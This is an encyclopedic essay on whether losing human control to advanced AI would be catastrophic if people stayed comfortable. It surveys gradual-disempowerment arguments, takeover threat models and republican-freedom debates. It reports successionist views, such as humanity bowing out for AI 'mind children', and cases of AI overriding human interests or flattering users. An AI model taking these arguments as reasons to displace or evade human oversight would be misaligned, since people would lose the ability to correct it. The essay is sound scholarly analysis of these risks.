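# Whether losing control to advanced AI is a catastrophe if people stay comfortable

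## What the scenario is, and what it means to lose control

The redundancy scenario is a possible future in which artificial intelligence (AI) does almost all the work and makes almost all the decisions that matter, while people live comfortably and nothing depends on them. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how bad that would be. Some rank it with human extinction. Others think it might do no harm, or might turn out better than a future in which people stayed in charge.

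In one version of such a future, every household in a town has a good home and a monthly income, which the state pays out of taxes on automated firms. AI systems catch most illnesses before the patient notices them, and there is more music, sport, travel and company on offer than anyone has time for. AI systems also manage the firms, decide court cases, choose and carry out research, and draft the laws and the budget. The townspeople still vote, but their representatives adopt whatever the AI advisers recommend, since none of them can follow the reasoning well enough to improve on it. Nobody mistreats anybody, but if the townspeople came to dislike the direction their society was taking, they would have no practical way to change it.

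In the redundancy scenario, people survive but have no other work to move to, and AI systems do the managing and write the laws as well. This can happen without a violent takeover, in which AI systems seize power against human resistance. People may have given up each task willingly because the AI did it better, a process that some researchers call gradual disempowerment. The scenario goes much further than ordinary job loss. The machines of the industrial revolution put millions of home workers out of a trade, but in time there was other work to move to, and people still owned the mills and wrote the factory laws.

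### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea predates the computer. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler argued partly in jest that people were creating their own successors. People would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off tame than wild, though he ended the letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. He expected the machines to be kind because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He conceded that they might one day reproduce without help, and the redundancy scenario is set after that has happened.

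A century later, Brad Darrach (1970) wrote *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine about an early robot. He reported that AI experts expected economic planners, generals and diplomats to hand more and more decisions to computers for speed and efficiency. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told him that switching off a system that ran a country's economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and that people who lost control to computers might never get it back. "If we're lucky," Minsky added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Another researcher, Ross Quillian, told Darrach that if people and machines came into conflict, he would be loyal to intelligent life, whatever medium it arose in. This is an early form of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for a suitable AI, or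 a civilisation of AIs, to replace humanity as the main shaper of the future.

In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) described how people might come to live in comfort. Governments would tax robot industries to fund pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth, until most of the population lived on pensions. He called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". Computers would take over policy making, law, engineering and research. People would keep the vote, robots would never get one, and voters could have laws written directly into the motives of the robot companies. But those companies, competing for customers, would build ever more accurate models of human psychology, until they steered people with small cues "like adults redirecting toddlers". It is hard to say whether the people or the companies would govern.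 Moravec did not expect the arrangement to last. In his *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he described the robots as humanity's "mind children", and thought that people should give the robots every advantage and bow out once humans could no longer contribute, after a comfortable retirement.

### What disempowerment means

Disempowerment is people's loss of the ability to determine their collective future, whether or not anyone is harmed. It is comfortable disempowerment when people's material welfare stays high. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) drew a distinction that explains why this phrase is not a contradiction, though it can sound like one.

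Power over someone is the ability to get that person to do things they would not otherwise do. Power to do something is a capacity to act, and Bales was most concerned with the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning in it. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses by definition. But one party can gain power to do things without another losing it. If a researcher cures cancer and gets rich, both the researcher and the patients can do more than before.

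This matters because the standard argument that AI systems will seek power is about power to achieve things. Money, resources and technology help with almost any goal, so an AI that pursues goals will tend to acquire them. It does not follow that people will end up with less. As Bales showed, an argument that moves straight from "AI will gain power" to "people will lose it" switches from one meaning of "power" to the other. The conclusion needs a further argument, for instance that the AI will take resources people need or use its wealth to control them.

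An AI can gain power over people while their own power to live well grows. Bales gives the example of an AI that becomes rich and employs people. It has power over them in the sense that it directs their working day, but if it pays well, they may also be able to build better lives than they could before. The AI might protect itself from interference just by keeping a few dangerous technologies out of human hands, much as governments do now. If the AI paid people a pension instead of a wage, this would be the redundancy scenario, except that an AI with no use for human labour and no fear of human resistance has less reason to control people at all. It also has one less reason to avoid harming them.

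Whether the well-paid employees suffer domination depends on how it is defined. Bales used the word for illegitimate power over others, and noted that not every case of command qualifies. A basketball coach who drills a willing team for its own good, for example, does not dominate it. On one view, command is not domination if it benefits the people under it. On another, the powerful party must also be acting for their benefit. Bales leaned towards this stricter test, and added that one should then weigh the harm of domination against the benefits. Republican political philosophy sets a still stricter standard, on which people are dominated if they are subject to a power that can interfere with them at will, even if it never does. An argument from freedom against even the kindest AI rule starts from this definition.

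The redundancy scenario's most distinctive form of disempowerment is what Bales called disenfranchisement, humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He imagined people keeping most of Earth's resources and running a flourishing society there, while AI systems built a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Individual people could live as well as anyone ever has, but humanity would have no say in nearly everything that happened. Bales was unsure whether to call this disempowerment, because he found it hard to separate that question from whether it is bad. He added that the answer may depend on when one asks. Once AI systems with moral claims of their own exist in great numbers, it might be just for them to have most of the influence, though people might still have had good reason not to create them.

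### What control consists of

Bales's distinctions concern who holds power. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) asked what people must be able to do to count as being in control. They objected that most writers on loss of control never define control and consider only control of the AI itself. They defined control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and then attain them reliably, or to "set and get goals". Winning a lottery doesn't count as control because it depends on luck, and wanting the sun to rise doesn't count because it would rise anyway.

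That last exclusion applies to the town described above. If food, housing and medicine arrive whatever the townspeople do, the townspeople do not control their own comfort by this definition.

Control on this account has several parts, and they can fail separately. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals, and to reset them when they turn out badly. They must be able to keep sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which writers on cybernetics call requisite variety. The goals of the different parts of the system must also fit together well enough, which is alignment in a broad sense. (AI researchers use the word more narrowly, for an AI trying to do what the people it serves want.) In the redundancy scenario, most of these parts may work well. AI systems sense and intervene far better than any ministry,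 with capacity to spare, and they may genuinely serve the wishes people have today. But people no longer have a part in setting the goals or, perhaps more seriously, in resetting them.

Chin and colleagues described humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that decide what future it lives in. Humanity has no central authority or agreed list of objectives, and its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating one another. Control comes in degrees, and humanity has had some to lose, though there is some force to the objection that a species like this never had control. When scientists noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. Humanity would have less control than it has had if people could no longer do even that.

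People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence lose some of their ability to establish facts. Conversely, people might keep control of what they care about without directing every AI system in detail. Small losses of control happen all the time, as when someone misses a train or a government loses an election. Chin and colleagues judge any loss by whether people can recover from it. Recovery would depend partly on human control, meaning people's ability to set the goals of AI systems and institutions, and to correct or replace them. The debate over the redundancy scenario is mostly about this ability.

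### When a loss counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, as would a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, accepted the aim but thought that "potential" needed a more precise definition. Suppose that a brutal regime takes over the world and has a 99 per cent chance of lasting until humanity dies out. This is plainly a catastrophe, but if potential means the best future still possible, the takeover has barely reduced it, because the regime might fall.

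Greaves therefore preferred to speak of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighting each by its probability. On her definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large share of what humanity's future could be expected to be worth. Leaving the condition of permanence aside, an event C qualifies if

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

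Here V is the value of the future, and E(V) is its expected value on present evidence. E_C(V) is the expected value if C happened, E_X(V) is the expected value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, and α is a large fraction; Greaves thought either 0.9 or 0.5 reasonable. In an invented example, the future is worth 100 in expectation and immediate extinction is worth 0. A comfortable future under AI worth 8 would then be an existential catastrophe at either value of α. One worth 30 would be a catastrophe at 0.5 but not at 0.9. One worth 60 would not be a catastrophe at either value, and if it were worth 150, AI rule would be a gain.

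The test concerns what an event causes, not what people learn from it. Greaves gave the example of a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent. Its subjects receive dreadful news when they find out, but the catastrophe happened earlier. People who lost control to AI but stayed comfortable could be in the same position, and might notice only decades later that they could no longer change course.

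The formula does not specify who is in charge or whether they are human. Ord also used "humanity" to mean something closer to intelligent life that began on Earth. Greaves concluded that AI replacing *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species "need not be a catastrophe" from an impartial point of view, provided that the AI had the intelligence and sentience that make human beings matter. Even replacement by AI systems that felt nothing might not be a catastrophe, if they went on to create great numbers of other beings with good lives. Those beings might include digital minds, which run on computers and may have experiences and interests of their own.

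Suppose the people on Earth are equally content in two versions of Bales's galaxy. In one, the AI civilisation beyond Earth consists of billions of happy minds, and in the other it consists of machinery that feels nothing and benefits nobody. If only welfare counts, the second future may have lost nearly all the achievable value, while the first may have lost none. The comfort of the people on Earth hardly affects how much value is lost. Much therefore depends on which values the AI systems would act on, and on whether there would be value lock-in, meaning that one set of values came to govern the future so firmly that no later argument or change of heart could alter it.

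Self-government can matter to an estimate of expected value in two ways. First, it is a safeguard, because a society that can still correct its course has option value, the extra worth of a choice that leaves other choices open while people learn more. The estimate should include that value. Second, self-government may be valuable in itself. Greaves mostly measured value by welfare, but she allowed that a large enough loss of some other kind of value could also make an event an existential catastrophe. This allows for the view that a humanity that no longer governs itself has lost something no comfort can replace. But anyone who puts comfortable disempowerment on a par with extinction for this reason alone has to believe not just that self-government matters, but that it accounts for a large fraction of the future's total value.

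The comparison with extinction is open to dispute because, on some views in population ethics, a painless early end to humanity would not be very bad. Greaves acknowledged that anyone who holds such a view would need a different standard of comparison.

Some writers conclude that people should keep control, either because governing themselves is part of what makes the future worth having or because people can't rely on rulers they have no power to remove. Others argue that displacement by AI may be benign, because what matters is how well lives go, and lives might go at least as well under AI as under people. A third group would accept a handover, a deliberate transfer of high-stakes decisions from people to AI, but only to the right kind of AI and under conditions people had settled beforehand.

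## How people could lose influence without an AI revolt

Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a takeover by an AI with aims of its own. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that people could lose just as much influence without any AI plotting against them. They claimed that large institutions have treated people tolerably well so far partly because governments can lose votes and firms can lose customers, but also because institutions need people to function. A firm needs workers and buyers, a treasury needs taxpayers, an army needs soldiers, and a film studio needs writers and an audience. Whoever runs such an institution has to keep those people alive and more or less cooperative, whatever they think of them.

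Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work. Once AI can do that work, they have less reason to, even if nobody ever decides to stop serving people. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may pursue an institution's targets more ruthlessly than human staff would. Where those targets already fit people's interests badly, the institution would then serve people even worse.

*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that people have become far more numerous, richer and longer-lived under governments and firms, so on balance these institutions have served them. The argument allows that governments also fight wars and firms poison rivers.

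### The economy

Economists' standard answer to fears of permanent mass unemployment is comparative advantage. Suppose an AI is ten times better than a person at bookkeeping and a hundred times better at designing chips. As long as computing power is limited, it pays to use the AI for chips and hire the person to keep the books. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, accepted this in principle in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in August 2025, but said that hiring people has costs of its own. Firms don't want to employ 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, because supervising them and fixing their mistakes would cost more than their work is worth. Adults could end up in the same position. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that machines might eventually do everything a person can do for less than it costs to feed one. Comparative advantage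 guarantees that there is some wage at which hiring a person pays, but that wage could be too low to live on.

Goodwill toward people would do little to prevent this loss of influence. In Duvenaud's example, a hospital that let a human surgeon operate when a machine was safer would look reckless, even in a society that was fond of human surgeons. Investors would likewise put their money into machines rather than education, leaving people still less able to compete.

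An obvious objection is that people would own the machines. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI-assisted coups, argued in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages. He expected wealth to become very concentrated, but still held by people.

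Duvenaud thought this protection was weaker than it sounds. He said that English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new industrial wealth went to other people, although some landowners profited greatly from coal and city rents. He also pointed out that ordinary savers in 2025 could not buy shares in leading AI companies such as Anthropic, which were still private. In the discussion under Davidson's essay, one participant objected that rules restricting who can buy such shares shut out AI systems at least as firmly as people. These rules explain why a few people might get much richer than the rest, but not why people as a whole would lose out to machines.

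Kulveit replied to Davidson that ownership and taxation both depend on a state that enforces them. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, as its forerunners did in the Middle Ages, but the King now has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. People could similarly own an automated economy in name but have little say in how it is run.

### The state

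Duvenaud argues that Western governments have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because free, educated people made countries rich and powerful. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. He borrowed an example from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, in which Prussia began to educate ordinary people in the eighteenth century because armies of musketeers had become more effective than knights and untrained peasants. The Prussian elite disliked the idea, but military competition left them little choice. Competition could also weaken ordinary people's position if countries no longer needed them.

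A government's need for workers can't be the only reason democracy survives. Wiblin pointed out that Britain would not cancel its elections as soon as its people stopped working, because people value democracy for other reasons. Duvenaud agreed that any decline would be slow.

Rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil instead of their people's work, are the nearest thing to a test. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such governments lose their incentive to look after citizens, and that states should tax AI use before the same thing happens to them. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Many Saudi citizens live well on government jobs and subsidies but have almost no say in how the country is run, which is close to comfortable disempowerment on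 a small scale. Duvenaud offered Norway as an example of a rentier state done well, but Norway was already a strong democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. So a state can stop depending on its people for much of its revenue and still answer to them. But Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals and army, and no state has yet been able to do without its population altogether.

People also influence governments by refusing to cooperate. In 2022, Canadian truckers who opposed a vaccine rule parked in Ottawa and sounded their horns for weeks. Duvenaud observed that nobody will be able to protest this way when trucks drive themselves. Soldiers can also refuse to take part in a coup, so a coup leader today has to persuade thousands of them to go along. If the army were automated, whoever held the right passwords could command it.

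He also thought that governments would gain a reason to restrict political freedom. If most people lived on a state income, the main way to get ahead would be to campaign for a larger share, and millions of people would have the time to do it. A government that tolerated this would keep changing course to satisfy one pressure group after another, and might fall behind rivals that had cracked down. Wiblin doubted that states would compete so fiercely. At a conference that Duvenaud helped to organise in 2025, one speaker argued that competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another participant responded with a model in which two rival powers keep spending heavily on welfare in a stable equilibrium.

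### Culture

The argument about culture is the least developed of the three, but it contains an idea that even Davidson admired. Norms, stories and political beliefs change as they spread from person to person. In the past they could only become so harmful, because a community whose customs stopped it from feeding or defending itself would shrink or be absorbed by a more successful neighbour. If machines grow the food and guard the border, a community can hold harmful ideas indefinitely without suffering shortages.

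AI would produce more of what people read and watch, and people would spend more of the day talking to it. Duvenaud pointed out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to retire an older model, GPT-4o, but had to back down because so many users had become closely attached to it. He acknowledged that nobody lost power in this case, because the users got what they wanted. But the episode suggested that people will campaign for society to spend resources on an AI they have grown fond of.

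Davidson replied that audiences would still choose. He argued that AI studios will compete to please people as long as people have most of the money, and that people who let addictive media ruin their lives will lose status, so fewer others will copy them. Kulveit thought this treated people's tastes as given, when tastes come from culture. He gave the example of anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money, that influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems doing the persuading. One of Kulveit's co-authors responded that people already own the businesses that make clickbait, and that this has not stopped those businesses from making it.

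Another participant in the discussion was more hopeful, and argued that content can only be made so engaging. Groups that paid for only one per cent of all content might therefore make it about as engaging as the rest, and people might then prefer the pro-human material. This is plausible for public argument, but less reassuring about AI companions, which influence people one at a time with no competing voice present.

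### How one loss speeds another

Any one of these losses would be easier to contain if the other two systems still worked well. Voters could tax AI firms and share out the money, or a wary public could boycott companies that had replaced their staff. Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses to happen together. Firms that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and media. A government that gets most of its revenue from those firms has reason to relax the rules on them. People who rely on AI for news and companionship may come to see limits on AI as backward and vote against them, which speeds up adoption.

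*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture at the start of this sequence because it gives people the values they use to govern everything else. The paper treats social media recommendation algorithms as proof that the process has begun. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because researchers still dispute how much those algorithms have changed anyone's politics.

Davidson asked why the links between the economy, the state and culture wouldn't keep all three serving people, as they do fairly well today. Wealthy citizens could insist on a responsive government, which would then protect their wealth. The links amplify whatever change comes first, in either direction, so the argument needs an initial push towards disempowerment. For Kulveit and colleagues, the push is that AI removes the need for human work in all three systems at about the same time. One of the co-authors told Davidson that the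 outcome to fear most was the spread of the belief that society should hand over as much power to AI as it can, as fast as it can, rather than people going without an income. Davidson accepted that ordinary economic competition could spread such a belief even while people stayed rich.

### Why obedient AI might not prevent it

If developers solve alignment, every AI will do what its operator wants. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls this winning "Phase 1". In Phase 2, people still have to keep control of a world in which AI outperforms them at nearly everything. He also warns that "gradual" disempowerment might take only a few years.

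80,000 Hours describes how Phase 2 could go wrong. At first, everyone who adopts AI gains power. A financial firm with AI traders beats its competitors, who then copy it, and politicians with AI advisers win elections. Later, a company's board overrules its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. Ministers discover that they don't understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. The systems have been pursuing measures of success that only roughly match what is good for people, and by the time the mismatch shows, it is hard for anyone to correct.

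People could lose influence even if no AI ever disobeys, because operators who put people first lose out to competitors. Duvenaud compared this with short online videos. Many viewers regret the hours they spend watching them, and many creators would rather make something better, but those who try lose their audience. If every creator had a perfectly loyal AI, the clickbait would probably just become more effective.

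It is also unclear whom a government's AI should obey. Kulveit thought that if it serves the state as an institution, officials will end up rubber-stamping decisions, and if it serves particular people, such as a president, a republic becomes a personal dictatorship. Davidson asked why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. The answer depends on whether the AI's day-to-day instructions would be based on those purposes or on the pressures of competition, and nobody has shown which.

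Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Davidson holds that the convincing versions of the argument either assume misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. Kulveit agreed if "aligned" means something like carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, but disagreed if it means that an AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. The second meaning is much closer to how AI companies use the word and to what they are trying to build.

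### Duvenaud's estimate

Duvenaud put his probability of doom by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. By "doom" he meant a world in which almost everything he values is gone, whether or not everyone is dead. He argued that competition has forced every animal species so far to evolve into something unrecognisable or die out, and he expects people to face the same choice unless they do something no other creature has managed.

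This figure covers both gradual and sudden loss of control, and he didn't divide it between the two when Wiblin asked. The future he considers most likely combines them: people lose touch with government and the army becomes automated, and then a coup or an AI takeover completes the loss of control. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors acknowledged that the paper does not cover this connection much, though it was a large part of that author's own interest in the subject.

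Duvenaud's 75 per cent estimate also depends heavily on what he values. He said it would fall to 5 or 10 per cent if he were content with whatever beings competition produced. The remaining risk would be a permanent world power with the wrong values. Two people who agreed on every forecast could therefore give estimates that far apart because they value different outcomes. Duvenaud expects competition to win out over global coordination, but he called his intuitions on this very weak and asked people not to take them too seriously.

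### Would people resist?

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argued that gradual scenarios leave out most of what sociologists know about technological change. They include feedback that makes matters worse but ignore feedback that would slow things down, such as a public backlash. They treat people as onlookers and assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere, although the European Union, the United States and China regulate it very differently.

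Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's reaction to the prospect of very advanced AI becomes strong enough to change how it develops, perhaps before it arrives. There are many precedents for workers resisting new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better at organising than weavers were. He imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and movements of people it has displaced.

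This is a fair criticism of the paper's smooth storyline, but it weakens the conclusion less. The Luddites failed to stop the spread of the looms they opposed. Jedlička himself accepts that a failed revolt can entrench the order it tried to overthrow, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Differences between regions also have mixed effects. A cautious region might preserve human influence and give others something to copy, or it might fall behind and come under pressure to catch up. Timing probably matters most, because a general strike is a serious threat only while the economy runs on human labour.

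### Would people get a warning and act on it?

Loyal AI advisers could warn people that they were losing control and suggest how to respond. Duvenaud called this the biggest reason for hope, but he had two worries. First, people often see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as before the First World War. Second, governments may not let citizens have AI that is fully on their side, because an AI that could organise a very effective protest would threaten whoever was in power. States might keep the unrestricted systems for themselves and allow everyone else only a weakened version.

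Davidson thought leaders and owners could easily coordinate to avoid losing power. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If alignment is solved, each of them can have a truthful and extremely capable assistant that would warn them if they were about to lose everything. They would also be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating once but all do better by cooperating. Cooperation can last because the parties can punish a cheat in the next round. Davidson put scenarios in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment at about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

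Kulveit and his coauthors replied that leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones. They added that even when everyone gains from cooperating, people still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously fair split. Some leaders might also knowingly accept a bargain that makes them rich and powerful for a century and then lets their AI do as it pleases. Kulveit also doubted that a few dozen people control a state or a large corporation, since the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it.

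Participants in this exchange repeatedly cite kings as rulers who kept their titles but not their power. One participant objected that the loss of power was far from gradual, and looked more like a violent takeover followed by some prudent surrenders. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed, and later British kings gave way partly because they knew about those executions.

Davidson also tried to build the strongest case against his own view. In it, about twenty companies compete in several rival blocs. AI that flatters its users sells better than AI that tells them hard truths, so companies stop offering the truthful kind, and people adopt beliefs that excuse what they are already doing. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. His disagreement with the paper is also narrower than it sounds. He disputes that all people would lose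 power, but he accepts that most of them might, as owners and officials came to need them less. It would make little practical difference to the people in the comfortable town whether a machine or a few dozen billionaires made the decisions they could not influence.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes giving AI systems a corporate form so that courts can hold them to account, responds to the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Davidson added that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond. Duvenaud predicted that voters will elect politicians who promise to protect jobs and keep people in charge, but that those politicians will fail because a country that slowed automation by itself would fall behind.

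Governments may also neglect a gradual loss of influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments rush emergency relief to each industry that visibly collapses, but never find the slow decline of people's part in the economy urgent enough to address. The scenario is not evidence, but governments have often handled slow problems this way.

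Laws passed early might not keep protecting people either. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a formal model in which AI systems' gains from trading with people fall to zero as they stop depending on people. In the model, institutions can protect people only while an AI's remaining dependence on people, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources that people need. The model assumes that AI systems bargain for themselves, but it also applies to bargaining between the people who own AI and everyone else. If the model is right, voters have the most leverage early on, when they also have the least reason to use it.

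### Tasks and influence

Researchers have tried to measure how much paid work AI could take over. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects, but agents have become much more capable since then.

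An index like this measures tasks, but a client who gives a project to an AI still chooses the project and can reject the result. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, people delegate decisions all the time and keep the ability to change the arrangement. A society could automate nearly all its work and keep that ability. It could also lose it while people still did much of the work, for instance if governments came to depend on a few systems that no official could replace.

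AI's progress on tasks still matters to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because they think people's influence rests partly on being hard to replace. An employer who can get more and more freelance work done by a machine needs freelancers less, even before replacing any of them. For now, workers' competition may come mostly from other people using AI, as predicted in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), and those people still earn wages and can vote.

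Nobody has a good measure of influence itself. Some of the paper's authors are working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would ask forecasters specific questions about how well people can get what they want from their institutions. Duvenaud explained that this is difficult because a politician who relies on an AI adviser may represent voters better than before or may have become its mouthpiece, and the two can look the same from outside. Even the share of national income that goes to people could mislead if AI systems or human-machine hybrids won the right to count as people.

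## The case for keeping people in charge

Much of the worry about losing influence is about its consequences, since institutions that no longer need people may stop treating them well. But some people would object to AI rule even if the AI stayed kind and governed competently forever, because they think people would still be unfree or the AI would still have no right to rule.

### Freedom under a kind master

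In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) discussed Marvin Minsky's remark that computers might keep people as pets if people were lucky. Sparrow thought that most researchers who worried about such a future had missed what is wrong with being a pet, because they had focused on how to make the AI friendly. An owner may feed a dog well and give it the run of the house, but the dog can run and play only as long as the owner allows.

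Sparrow drew on Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to revive the republican theory of freedom. On Pettit's account, one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. it is able to interfere with the other party,
2. its power to do so is arbitrary, and
3. that power covers at least some of the choices open to the other party.

Power is "arbitrary" here if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people it affects, as those people judge their own interests. It need not be random or spiteful. An elected parliament interferes with taxpayers when it passes a tax, but it does not dominate them as long as they can make it answer for the tax. A slave owner who never gives an order dominates the slave without interfering at all.

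The rival idea is negative liberty, which holds that people are free if nobody actually stops them from doing what they want. By that standard, people in the redundancy scenario might be freer than anyone alive today. Sparrow suspected that the idea appealed to writers on friendly AI partly because technology companies and their founders, who already hold great power over the public, pay for some of the research. That suspicion may be correct, but it doesn't help decide which account of freedom is right.

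Sparrow argued that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, so a friendly AI's power would be arbitrary even if it interfered only when this served people's interests. A ruler who happens to serve those interests could stop at any time, and for Pettit what matters is whether anything would prevent that.

It would also not be enough for the AI to ask people what they wanted, listen to their debates and carry out the result, more like a civil service than a legislature. Sparrow saw some merit in this, but held that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government has to give its citizens reasons they can accept, and they have to be able to stop it if they are not convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability in almost everything, could presumably defeat any attempt to overthrow it, which is why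 researchers want it to be friendly. The consultations would therefore last only as long as the AI chose to hold them.

Sparrow also considered an AI guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. He thought it would still dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. For people to be free, the AI would have to be unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. He doubted that anyone could limit a superintelligence in this way, and wondered whether an AI so limited would count as an agent at all. Fixing an AI's motives would also fix its idea of what is good for people, which is a form of value lock-in, and that idea might come to differ from their own.

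Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. It accounts for how domination affects people even when nothing bad happens to them. Sparrow noted that many women and employees know what it is like to spend the day guessing what a powerful person wants and trying not to annoy them. People living under a superintelligence might try to win its favour in the same way, and would find it hard to plan without wondering how it would react.

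The test assumes that people can usually tell when someone dominates them. But a very good ruler might make its subjects so comfortable that they felt no need to defer, and passing the test would then prove little.

### Would God dominate people too?

Morgan Luck, another philosopher, replied to Sparrow in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024). As Luck summarized it, Sparrow's argument is that people should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them, so they should not want one to exist. Luck then restated the argument with God in place of the AI.

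He needed only a minimal philosophical idea of God, as a being at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the AI. This God might never intervene in the world but must be able to. Nobody could overthrow such a being or meet it as an equal, and its goodness would not cancel its power, just as friendliness does not cancel the AI's. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. Many people, including some nonbelievers, hope that God does exist, so they have to reject one of the premises. Luck used the same comparison against Sparrow's doubt about agency. A perfectly good God cannot want to do evil, and a decent person cannot want to torture a child for fun, but nobody concludes that they are not agents.

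Luck rejected the first premise. He imagined two futures in which humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself, sinks into decadence and grows afraid of losing its luxuries. In both, humanity decides to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests when that is appropriate, and it stops the attack. Only the second AI dominates humanity, but Luck thought the second future was clearly better.

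Luck concluded that people should want optimal rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have while something more powerful can still interfere for the right reasons. He found support in the work of Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some arbitrary power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy that matter more. Luck did not claim that adults are like children, and he said he was not particularly confident that a real superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

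An atheist who is glad that there is no God can accept Luck's parallel without discomfort. The cases also differ in an important way, because God is good by definition, while the builders of an AI would have to judge its goodness from tests and its behaviour so far. But this difference bears only on whether the AI might turn out badly, and Sparrow set out to show that AI rule would be disastrous even if it turned out well. On that point Luck has the stronger argument. Few people would choose the first future for the sake of human freedom, so freedom from domination must be one good among several, and the others can outweigh it.

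His example shows less about government, though. The AI in the second future prevents an atrocity against third parties. Even a strict republican wants somebody to be able to stop a murderer, but it doesn't follow that people should want a ruler over their own affairs. Pettit allows that domination varies in intensity and extent, so an AI that could block wars of extermination and do nothing else would dominate people far less than one that also set their taxes. But it is doubtful that anyone could build an AI strong enough to block those wars and unable to set taxes. The comparison with parents is weaker still, because children grow up, and in the meantime a court can take them away from a cruel parent.

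### Are people free of masters now?

By Pettit's conditions, many people already live under domination. Some have employers who can dismiss them without giving a reason, some live under governments they cannot vote out, and some run small businesses through online platforms that could close their accounts at any time. Under AI rule, these people would have a different master, and in some respects perhaps a less demanding one, since someone with a secure income no longer has to please a boss.

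The question, then, is how much domination there would be compared with today, and there are reasons to expect more. Today's powerful people and organisations compete with one another and depend on those they dominate. An employee can resign, join a union or vote for a law against unfair dismissal, and even a dictator needs soldiers. Someone who fell out with the kind of superintelligence Sparrow describes would have nobody to appeal to and nowhere else to go. But the same would be true if a few dozen people commanded armies of obedient AI. A republican should object to them just as strongly, so it isn't enough that some human being is in charge.

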